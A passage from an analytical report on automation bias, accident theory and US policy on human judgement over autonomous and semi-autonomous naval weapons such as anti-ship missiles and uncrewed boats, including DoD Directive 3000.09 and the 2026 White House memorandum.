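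The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which makes about 1,580 easier rounds with any AI advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, many of the people who appear to have rejected correct advice had already given the right answer, and the conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias would be unreliable. The bottom row of the table does not have this problem, because it covers only rounds in which the advice was wrong.

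The researchers also told participants that each adviser had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The young, educated public barely distinguished between the two, switching in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of cases. Although it is encouraging that people with some training pay attention to this information, the label the cadets responded to was unrelated to accuracy, because the researchers had decided at random whether each recommendation would be right.

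A navy could make the same mistake with recognition software tested only in empty water. Operators told that the software had passed its tests would probably trust it more, which would be harmful in a busy shipping lane if the tests had never included a ferry.

How much people say they trust AI seems to be a weak guide to how they use it. The cadets and the public had nearly the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI, but one group followed wrong advice twice as often as the other.

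### When the machine is right

A supervisor who rejected every recommendation would catch all the wrong ones but also overrule all the correct ones. Suppose that software labels 10,000 contacts and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A supervisor corrects 90 of the 100 errors but also overrules 2 per cent of the correct labels, which adds 198 new errors. The total is now 208 wrong labels, about twice as many as the software made alone. Supervisors therefore have to be more selective about overruling software when it is more accurate.

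This count gives every error the same weight, although some do more harm than others. Wrongly vetoing a shot at an incoming missile could sink the ship, and wrongly allowing a shot at an airliner could kill hundreds of civilians. When a crew is attacking a distant ship and is not in danger, a mistaken veto usually means only a missed opportunity. A navy can therefore accept many more mistaken vetoes from the person checking an attack than from the person supervising its air defences.

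Civilian experiments suggest that giving people a good machine does not reliably improve their decisions. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, but did better with more information about the patient's circumstances. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated them as independent of their own information.

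The second mistake is particularly relevant to a combat information centre. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a missile or an aircraft, and the software, which is right 80 per cent of the time in either case, says it is a missile. If a separate, equally accurate sensor agrees, the chance that it is a missile rises to 94 per cent. If the officer only looks at the same speed and course that the software used, the chance remains 80 per cent, although the check may feel like a second confirmation. A supervisor needs information the software did not have, such as a call from the carrier or a report from a pilot who can see the contact.

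Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online were similarly reluctant to use AI advice, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers recommend letting the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and giving people the rest, with the AI's prediction. This may suit fact-checking, where a wrong answer can be corrected, but it would be a risky way to select targets, because recognition software can be confident about kinds of ship absent from its training data, as the tests on satellite images showed for tankers.

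Psychologists call trust calibrated when people rely on a machine about as much as its accuracy justifies. To do this, people need to know how well the machine is working at the moment, not just on average. Suppose that an IFF set gets an answer from 90 per cent of friends and from no enemies, and that one contact in 20 is an enemy. A contact that does not answer then has about a 34 per cent chance of being an enemy. If a fault means that only 60 per cent of friends answer, that chance falls to 12 per cent. A crew that does not know about the fault, like the new watch on the Gettysburg, will think a silent contact is almost three times as likely to be an enemy as it really is.

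Simulator studies have therefore examined whether telling people how reliable an aid is improves how they use it, including with a rifle-mounted identification set that works much like IFF. The West Point cadets' response to statements about testing suggests that trained people at least adjust to such information, though it helps only if it is accurate and current.

Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 research review that found the most effective designs make people check the output independently. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. On a warship, reading a long explanation would also take up much of the 37 seconds available.

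### One person and many missiles

The Tactical Tomahawk, a land-attack missile that crews can redirect in flight, created a new supervisory job. The US Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in a single strike and wanted some of them to circle until someone found them a target. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain studied how much of this work a computer should do.

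The experiments used a scale with ten levels of automation. At level 1, the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. The important change for safety comes between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the action goes ahead even if the supervisor is not paying attention.

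Different parts of a decision may need different levels of automation. Cummings and Guerlain thought that the computer should find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, since searching through 128 of them would overwhelm anyone. They thought that choosing the best missile from that list was less suitable for automation. For example, the controller might know from an intelligence report that a second target was about to appear and want to save a missile for it, but the software could not take this into account.

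They then tested whether a computer's recommendation would help with that choice. The participants were 64 University of Virginia students, who had about an hour and a half of training, had to pass a quiz, and worked with printed versions of the display. One version showed only the data, and the other also marked suggested solutions. The results showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve performance. The researchers therefore kept automation to a minimum for the retargeting decision. The experiment was useful because it found the problem before anyone had built the system, but the evidence is modest, because students making two decisions on paper work under very different conditions from a naval officer with missiles in the air.

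The number of weapons one person can supervise depends on how long each check takes. If a check takes 20 seconds, checking all 128 missiles once takes about 43 minutes. If every missile needs a check every five minutes, one person can manage 15, with no time left to redirect any. A better display can shorten the checks. Cummings describes one with a map of all the missiles and targets and a bar that shows when each missile will hit or run out of fuel. The same person must divide their attention between the map and a second screen for retargeting and messages.

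Averages are also a poor basis for deciding how many missiles one person should supervise, because emergencies do not arrive at regular intervals. If two missiles turn towards neutral ships within the same 20 seconds, the second has to wait, even if the previous hour was quiet. A software fault shared by all the missiles makes such overlaps more likely, and would leave the supervisor with the least time for each missile when supervision was most needed. An operator with several armed drone boats would face the same problem, plus the delay of a radio link.

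### From the laboratory to a warship

The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, and a navy would be unlikely to put such an inaccurate system into service. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who judges 20 contacts per watch, using software that errs once in 1,000 contacts, would meet a mistake about once in 50 watches and may have stopped looking for one by then. The cadets' figure of 8 per cent could therefore be too low for a real system, although a naval operator would know the job better than a cadet taking a twelve-minute survey.

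The stakes were also different. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade for taking part, and faced no consequences for rejecting a true warning. A crew that has spent hours shooting down real missiles has a strong reason to believe the next warning. Such a crew would probably be more willing than the participants to accept a machine's "hostile" label, and less willing to accept its "friendly" label.

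The participants also worked alone, whereas a ship's captain relies on a team. Among these experiments, only those of the TADMUS programme studied teams of naval officers, and the equipment they used is now about 30 years old.

The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission. Someone watching an automatic gun is more likely to make an error of omission, because the gun fires without operator input. Experience may not protect against this. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 1998 study found that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. In a study of radiologists, however, the less experienced were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation. Putting a navy's most senior people at the console may therefore reduce errors of commission but not errors of omission.

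A more realistic experiment would put naval teams on full watches with software that is nearly always right, and occasionally insert a fault. With one fault in every four-hour watch, observing 100 faults would take 400 hours, or 2,400 hours of officers' time for six-person teams. That would be enough to estimate the share of faults that teams catch to within about 10 percentage points, for one version of the display. Even then, faults would be far more frequent than at sea, and the officers would soon learn to expect one in every watch.

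## Accident theory and the dispute over whether autonomy raises the risk

Experiments can show how well a person or a team catches a machine's mistakes, but not how often a whole warship, with hundreds of people and many thousands of parts, will go wrong in a way that nobody foresaw. Sociologists have studied this question in power stations, aircraft and submarines. Two reports from 2016 apply their answers to autonomous weapons, one by Scharre and the other, *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

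### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction with tight coupling. In complex interaction, seemingly unrelated parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling, which he defined as having "no slack or buffer or give between two items", lets a failure spread before anyone can work out what is happening.

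His best-known example is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. In Scharre's summary, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for another system hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. The control room already had about 2,000 alarms, so another would probably have helped little.

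Calling an accident inevitable is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any accident that has some chance of happening in each drill will happen eventually, whether that takes ten years or 1,000. Perrow's more useful claim is that nobody can reliably calculate how long it will take, because analysts may not have thought of the dangerous combination. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about one in 100 flights and its managers at about one in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

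### Organisations that have few accidents

Research on high-reliability organisations studies groups that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. The usual examples are air traffic control centres, nuclear power stations and aircraft carrier crews. These organisations pay constant attention to small failures, learn from near misses, train continually and let the people closest to a problem act on it.

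The US Navy's submarine safety programme is good evidence that this can work. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It then introduced strict controls on design, materials, construction and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, the Scorpion, which the programme had not certified. Submarines also changed in other ways, so the programme may not explain the whole fall, but the fall is too large to put down to luck. Scharre doubts that every military community could copy the programme, and points out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

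Aircraft carriers are a more awkward example, because one of them, the Saratoga, fired two missiles at a Turkish destroyer in 1992. A carrier can be highly reliable at flight operations and much less so at firing missiles, probably because its flight-deck crew launches and lands aircraft every day and learns at once from each mistake, while its missile team mostly rehearses and hardly ever fires.

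### Both theories in a missile control room

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, in a passage UNIDIR reproduces. The first three columns below draw on his comparison, and the last applies it to a warship.

| Question | High-reliability research | Normal accident theory | In a missile control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do backups help? | Yes, they make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add hidden interactions and encourage people to take risks | An IFF check misleads a crew that does not know it is faulty |
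| Who should decide? | People on the spot | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones | The console operator sees the odd reading, but the flagship may know where the friendly jets are |
| Is training enough? | Constant practice keeps standards high | Nobody can train for what nobody has imagined | Practice with live missiles creates a hazard of its own |
| Do organisations learn? | Yes, from accidents and simulations | Blame and poor reporting get in the way | The Danish navy had not heard of the American Harpoon launch of 1981 |

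The control room is complex nearly all the time, because so many displays depend on the same software and tracks, but how tightly it is coupled varies. A crew planning an attack on a ship 100 kilometres away can stop, ask a question and start again. The crew has almost no slack once the missile ignites, or once an enemy missile comes over the horizon. Perrow's theory therefore gives more reason to worry about air defence, and about the minutes after any launch, than about planning an attack.

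The Taiwanese launch of 2016 fits both theories. A faulty display helped cause the mix-up over the fire plugs, which is the kind of interaction Perrow describes. But for years the crew had broken rules that a high-reliability organisation would have enforced. To prevent a repeat, someone who follows Perrow would take the live missiles out of the rehearsal, while a high-reliability researcher would train the crew better and have inspectors check the plugs. Taking out the missiles seems safer, because it still works when the crew is tired and confused.

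### Rare failures that repeat

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may work properly under most conditions, and may even fail less often than a weapon whose every attack needs a person's approval. His argument is about what happens when it does fail:

1. The risk depends on how often a weapon fails and on how much harm each failure does.
2. The harm depends on how long the weapon carries on before a person can correct it. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach.
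3. If a person has to approve each attack, that person can see that the first one went wrong and refuse the second.
4. An autonomous weapon does not wait for approval, so the same fault can cause one wrong attack after another until the ammunition runs out.
5. Identical weapons share the fault, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes.
6. An autonomous weapon can therefore fail less often and still do more harm.

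A launcher that fails less often can still fire more bad shots if it fires enough missiles each time it fails. As a hypothetical example, suppose one launcher needs human approval before each shot. It goes wrong on one mission in 100, and somebody always stops it after one bad shot. A second launcher needs no approval and goes wrong on only one mission in 1,000, but then fires all 16 of its missiles at the wrong ships. Over 1,000 missions, the first launcher would fire about 10 bad shots and the second about 16. If the second launcher carried only four missiles, it would fire about four bad shots and be the safer of the two.

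The size of the magazine therefore matters a great deal, and a single missile can make only one wrong attack. Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. Each has a fairly close counterpart at sea:

| Scharre's example | Counterpart at sea | Wrong attacks before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | A missile fired at a ship the crew has located | One, within a small area |
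| Harpy, which can search for over two and a half hours | A missile sent to search for any suitable ship | One, but with more time and space in which to find a wrong target |
| A drone that asks before each shot | An uncrewed boat that asks before each shot | Usually one |
| A drone that attacks by itself | An uncrewed boat that attacks by itself | As many as it has missiles |

His argument thus applies most strongly to armed boats that choose their own targets, and only weakly to the missiles navies have fired for decades. Even with those missiles, a crew loses the benefit of the third step if it fires several before learning where the first one went.

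Scharre's main evidence is the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. He says people were in the loop both times and, although they failed to prevent the mistakes, kept them from turning into mass fratricide. The second case fits this description poorly, because by his own account nobody knowingly approved that shot. People did stop the system after each mistake, but the second came just over a week after the first, even though the army had by then put its batteries on standby to prevent automatic shots.

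### Why adding a person may not be enough

Scharre wants software to do the fast, precise work while a person keeps the power to stop it. His model for this is an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software marks the sky around friendly aircraft as a no-fire zone, and a person then confirms each target.

UNIDIR argues that teams of humans and machines do not prevent unintended harm on their own. Automation takes over part of the operator's job but also changes the rest, because the operator now has to understand what the software is doing, predict what it will do next and notice when it is wrong. This is hardest when the machine acts without a new order, when the operator does not fully understand how it works, and when it reports little about its next step. A weapon searching for ships far from its operator could easily meet all three conditions.

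The operator may also have less opportunity to supervise the weapon than its designers intended. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who cares more about keeping radio silence to surprise the enemy than about monitoring the weapon. People tend to take more risks when they think a backup will protect them. If an accident follows, the operator may get the blame for a system that nobody in that position could have understood.

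Much of UNIDIR's evidence comes from civilian fields such as aviation. It shows that people working with machines still have accidents, but not that machines alone would have fewer. A supervisor might miss the first wrong shot and still prevent the tenth, so UNIDIR's objection is compatible with Scharre's argument. The two reports are also not fully independent, because Scharre attended UNIDIR's expert meeting in 2016 and in his report he thanks a UNIDIR researcher for comments.

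### The case for judging results

The opposing case starts with how often people make mistakes. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four girls cutting grass with sickles on a ridge and mistook them for people digging, one of them apparently with a weapon. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003.

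CNA therefore thinks governments should focus on how many mistaken attacks occur rather than on whether a person pulls the trigger. It wants safeguards at every stage, from testing and planning to the final decision. Commanders in Afghanistan did something like this from 2009. They studied normal civilian life in an area and planned operations so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under fire. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or the troops.

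The second Patriot shootdown illustrates CNA's point. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the American jet as friendly, but nobody at the battery matched that report to the battery's own track. Planners had also chosen the battery's location and had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. At each of these points, all before the last few seconds, a person had a chance to prevent the accident. A navy has similar chances when it sets routes for its helicopters, closes a firing area or decides how old a sighting can be and still be used for targeting.

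In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller, a professor of international law, objects that critics compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and stays calm. Real people use mental shortcuts, especially when they are in danger and short of time. In one study, Patriot operators saw aircraft that behaved partly like friends and partly like enemies. The order in which they received the same information changed their decisions, and misleading clues harmed their judgement more when they came early. In another study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

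A machine does not get tired or frightened, and engineers can correct a fault in every copy at once. If software made fewer mistakes than a crew, insisting on the crew's judgement would mean accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle. Heller thinks it is "only a matter of time" before software makes fewer mistakes.

Heller's account of people is well supported, but his forecast about machines needs an error rate that nobody has published for anti-ship missiles. The people who write a weapon's targeting rules also have biases, although they have time to check their work. In CNA's evidence from Afghanistan, commanders added safeguards before the final decision but kept the person who made it, so their success does not show that a force could do without that person. CNA's casualty figures also leave out the times when someone held fire. In one of its examples, helicopter crews attacking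 a convoy in 2010 noticed brightly coloured clothing, suspected that they were hitting women, and stopped. There were 23 civilian casualties by then, and there would probably have been more if nobody had been watching.

### Is authorisation before launch enough?

Another view is that human control matters mainly when someone authorises the launch. Part of the argument comes from Heller, who points out that an autonomous weapon carries out rules and does not decide anything in the human sense, so the people who chose what it may attack have already made the decision. There is also a practical argument in the case of anti-ship missiles. The commander knows the orders, the shipping and the position of friendly forces, and usually has minutes or hours to think, while a person watching the missile in flight may see only a blurred echo for a few seconds. Navies have relied on authorisation before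 launch since the 1960s, because a fire-and-forget missile allows no human control afterwards.

Scharre gives the best reply. Someone who fires at one known radar can consider what is next to it, whereas someone who sends a weapon to search a wide area can judge only whether attacking radars there is acceptable in general. The same is true of ships. A commander who authorises a shot at a frigate seen ten minutes ago is judging that frigate and the few vessels near it. If the sighting is 90 minutes old, the commander is approving an attack on whatever target the seeker selects in an area of more than 4,000 square nautical miles. Authorisation before launch therefore gives real control over a narrow search but much less over a wide one.

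### Speed in defence and in attack

The need for speed is a strong argument for automating defences. CNA mentions supersonic missiles that fly just above the waves and leave a crew very little time to react. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defences that can fire without waiting for approval, and accepts that these countries need such defences when many missiles arrive together.

In an attack on a distant ship, by contrast, asking a person to check the target adds little risk. In the earlier example of a target sighted 30 minutes before the seeker switches on, the missile and its recognition software picked a neutral ship in about 12 per cent of shots. Waiting one more minute for a check before launch raises this by about 0.7 percentage points, because the target has had longer to move. The check is therefore worth the delay if it prevents more than about 6 per cent of the wrong-ship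 shots.

There are exceptions. Two fleets may find each other at the same moment, and the one that fires first may win. A target may also be about to disappear into a port or a shipping lane. But a crew about to lose its target among merchant ships also has a reason to hold fire, because the missile could hit one of them.

Jamming is a better argument than speed for autonomy in attack, because it can prevent a boat from asking its operator for approval. Scharre replies that communications under jamming are rarely all or nothing. A short-range link to a crewed ship or aircraft nearby may still let the boat send a picture and receive approval. This seems reasonable for a boat working with a fleet, but less so for one operating alone.

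### Better recognition or a human check

After a fire-and-forget missile is launched, only its software can reject a wrong ship. In the four confirmed cases of a missile hitting the wrong ship, a person approved the launch and the seeker then made the final choice of target. Software that could tell a container ship from an aircraft carrier might have spared the Atlantic Conveyor in 1982, whereas an officer's review of the launch would not have. Such software would not help if the attackers had chosen the wrong ship before launch.

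If the missile has a data link, a person can also check the seeker's choice. The 30-minute example assumed software that accepts 5 per cent of neutral ships as the target. Halving that rate would cut the share of missiles that pick a neutral ship from 12 to about 6 per cent. A supervisor would have to veto half of the wrong choices to get the same result. If engineers cut the rate to 0.5 per cent, the share would fall to about 1.3 per cent, and a supervisor using the original software would have to catch almost nine in ten wrong choices to match that. Better recognition could therefore prevent more wrong choices than a human check, particularly if the person sees only the image that the software has already classified.

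A person with other information can still catch mistakes that software misses. Scharre describes an American crew over Serbia in 1999 steering a bomb by camera towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew steered the bomb into an empty field. Software programmed only to look for a radar might also have rejected the church, but it would not have treated a church as worse to hit than any other wrong target.

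Commanders may also offset the benefit of better software by accepting larger search areas. If engineers halve the rate of false acceptances and commanders accept search areas twice as large, the expected number of neutral ships wrongly accepted stays the same. A 30-minute search area doubles in only 12 more minutes. CNA found a similar problem with armed drones in Afghanistan. The drones had excellent cameras and precise weapons, but their rate of incidents with civilian casualties was ten times that of crewed aircraft. CNA blames the wider targeting process, including a complicated chain of command and procedures that had become inadequate because people trusted the drone. The figure comes from one period of one war, but it suggests that a good sensor isn't enough to make a weapon safe.

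### When nobody is on board

Most defences that fire automatically are on crewed ships, vehicles and bases. Scharre considers this an important safeguard, because the weapon is wired to the console and someone can walk over and disable it. A remote supervisor depends on software and a radio link, so a single fault or intrusion could make the weapon fire and also block the command to stop.

People close to a weapon may still fail to notice a fault. The crew of the Niels Juel noticed a warning in 2024 and called for help, but the sailor at the console on the Jin Jiang thought his missile was harmless. Removing the crew removes people who might notice a fault or cause one, and it is not clear which effect is larger. Cameras, power sensors and a separate switch that cuts off the launcher could do part of the crew's job, but only for faults that the designers expected.

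The boat's behaviour after losing contact probably matters more. Scharre describes three possible rules. A "fail-safe" boat attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" boat may also use limited force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" boat may attack new targets that it finds. He thinks the fail-dangerous rule may sometimes be justified but doubts that the fail-deadly rule is needed. Unlike with a frigate, nobody dies if an uncrewed boat holds fire and sinks, so its owner can accept the risk of waiting for better evidence.

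### How a mistaken launch could lead to retaliation

Scharre also warns that a weapon's mistake could escalate a crisis. There seems to be no documented case of automated weapons setting off an exchange of fire between two states, so what follows is reasoning about how it could happen.

Suppose two navies are watching each other in a strait during a crisis, and one side's uncrewed boat mistakenly fires a missile that hits the other side's frigate. The frigate's commander sees an attack and has to assume more missiles are coming. The boat's owner may need several minutes to find out what happened. The commander would have little reason to believe an apology, because a real attacker trying to delay a response would say the same thing. The commander fires at the boat and at the nearest enemy warship. That warship's crew may not know about the first missile, in which case they will think the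 commander started the fighting.

Automation could make this faster. Software might label every contact near the boat as hostile, and commanders on both sides might act on those labels. If both navies had boats that could fire in self-defence without a communications link, two of them could exchange fire before either government knew about the first shot. Scharre compares this with the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Regulators blamed an automated sale, which took 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, and its interaction with high-speed trading programs, although others dispute this. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no equivalent body could make both navies stop firing.

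The comparison is limited because the automatic defences that navies use today shoot at incoming missiles, not at the ships that launched them, so a person still has to decide to retaliate. People have sometimes shown restraint. Pakistan did not fire back when an Indian missile crashed on its territory in 2022. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would have been much larger and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

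Pausing before retaliating is probably less dangerous than pausing before shooting down a missile, because a ship can defend itself while its commander finds out what happened. An order to hold retaliatory fire would still be hard to follow in a crowded strait, where a commander who waits may lose the ship to a second missile.

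## Rules and safety reviews that require human judgement

In all four confirmed cases of an anti-ship missile hitting the wrong ship, a person had approved the launch, so a rule requiring only human approval would not have prevented any of them. American policy requires more than approval, but it lets the people using the weapon set the most important limits, such as how old a sighting may be.

### What the directive asks of every weapon

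The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

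The more specific duties probably do more for safety. They apply to semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, so they cover ordinary fire-and-forget missiles.

Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The weapon's operating environment must also be monitored for changes that call for new tests. These requirements address the hazard of a seeker choosing the wrong ship, but the directive sets no acceptable error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also does not require a semi-autonomous weapon to finish its tests before entering service. The Navy put LRASM 1.1 into service before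 the missile's dedicated operational testing began.

**Limits on time and area.** A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further input from an operator. A fire-and-forget missile can't request input, so it would have to end the attack. Such a limit could have saved the Moonlight in 2006, because the missile that hit it had flown far beyond the corvette it was meant for. It would have given less protection to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was close to the carriers and so probably inside any area the Argentine pilots would have set. The rule also allows a very wide search if the commander intends one.

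Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. The Congressional Research Service adds that operators and commanders need training in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These measures are most useful for preventing unintended launches, because they address the kind of confusion that led to the launch from the Jin Jiang. However, operators who can switch a function off before launch may still be unable to stop a missile in flight, and the directive does not require that ability for semi-autonomous weapons.

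**Lost communications.** If an uncrewed craft lost its communications link, the 2012 version allowed its semi-autonomous weapons to attack only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. The 2023 version has no separate rule for this. The change may matter less than it seems, because a boat designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous, and its developers would normally need senior approval. Still, officials can now approve a design that the old rule prohibited.

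The new text also does not specify what a boat should do with an order that arrives late. The general limits on time and area would help only if the designers had used them to set an expiry time for the order.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check whether the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", which for an anti-ship missile would include nearby ferries and container ships.

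Four groups of weapons are exempt:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks.
- Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The third exemption is broader than the second. A gun defending a crewed frigate qualifies for the second only if its purpose is to intercept an attack that is urgent or too large for people to handle. The directive sets no such condition for a gun defending a drone boat, even though nobody on the boat would die if the gun did not fire. Both exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but the directive does not specify how to treat a small boat with people in it, which an uncrewed vessel in a crowded strait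 would often meet.

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Exempt weapons must still meet the general requirements for testing and controls, and officials are supposed to record why a weapon is exempt.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Breaking Defense contrasts a clear Pentagon statement from 2019 with later refusals to discuss particular weapons. A spokesperson also declined to discuss them in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The review may have gone unused because the armed forces were cautious about autonomous weapons,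 or because the exemptions covered everything they wanted to build.

### Why LRASM can count as semi-autonomous

LRASM searches for and recognises a ship without help, but the Pentagon told the New York Times in 2014 that the missile was only semi-autonomous. The argument is that an operator chooses a particular ship or flotilla before launch, and the missile merely finds it. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify possible targets by itself, as long as an operator decides which to attack.

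Critics think this concedes too much. The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 2015 that a missile that determines which of several ships to attack is selecting a target in any ordinary sense. The directive's glossary gives him some support, since it defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". An operator identifies the target on a display before launch, and the missile identifies it again among the ships it finds. If the two identifications differ, the missile attacks the ship it identified.

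Just Security raises a related problem with "specific target groups". If drones set out to attack a tank formation that a crew saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Ships in a flotilla can scatter too, and at 25 knots each could be more than eight nautical miles from the last sighting after 20 minutes.

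The directive also sets no minimum probability that only the operator's selected targets are in the seeker's view. In the earlier calculation, with one neutral ship per 100 square nautical miles, a search area based on a ten-minute-old sighting had a 58 per cent chance of containing no neutral ships. With a 30-minute-old sighting, the chance was 0.7 per cent. A crew could do everything possible to improve these odds and still fire into an area that almost certainly contained a neutral ship.

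A defender of the missile might read "targets" to mean only ships that the software would accept. If the software rejects 95 per cent of neutral ships, there is a 78 per cent chance at 30 minutes that it accepts none. On this reading, better recognition makes it easier for a missile to qualify as semi-autonomous, if the error rate is accurate.

This reading has some logic, because given equally old sightings, a missile that can recognise its target should endanger fewer neutral ships than one that attacks any large radar echo, although it does more of the choosing itself. Sending LRASM through the senior review would at least make three officials ask about the risk to other ships. Limiting how old a sighting may be, or how much traffic may be in the area, would reduce that risk more directly, however the missile is classified.

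Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the department is serious about having a process but calls the directive as a whole an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### After the June 2026 memorandum

The White House issued its memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so the deadline for updating the directive was 3 September. The department had published no update by the end of that month, though it may have issued one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. For now, outsiders can judge only the 2023 text.

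The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. Robustness includes performing adequately outside the intended conditions, which is a demanding standard for software that recognises ships. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A missile without a data link could hardly meet that definition after launch, unless changes made to later missiles count as corrective action.

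The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. These methods could be more useful to a navy than new definitions if they required tests among civilian ships, but the memorandum does not mention ships or specify what the methods should measure.

A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new directive would prevent mistakes by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and by software that only recommends targets. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into hitting an ally, because the United States could then lose its bases in that country.

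His concern about recommendations is well founded. The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire on a friendly jet based on information from people and machines, and no autonomous weapon selected the jet. CSIS wants the directive to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon. This would close a gap, but the definition would still exclude software that only labels a contact and leaves the decision to a captain.

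### The targeting doctrine and the Navy's autonomy levels

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 is also unpublished. Bloomberg reviewed it and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter says faster warfare and enemies' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it.

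The same document tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking or communication, and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. It also says that AI raises serious moral and legal problems that need clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

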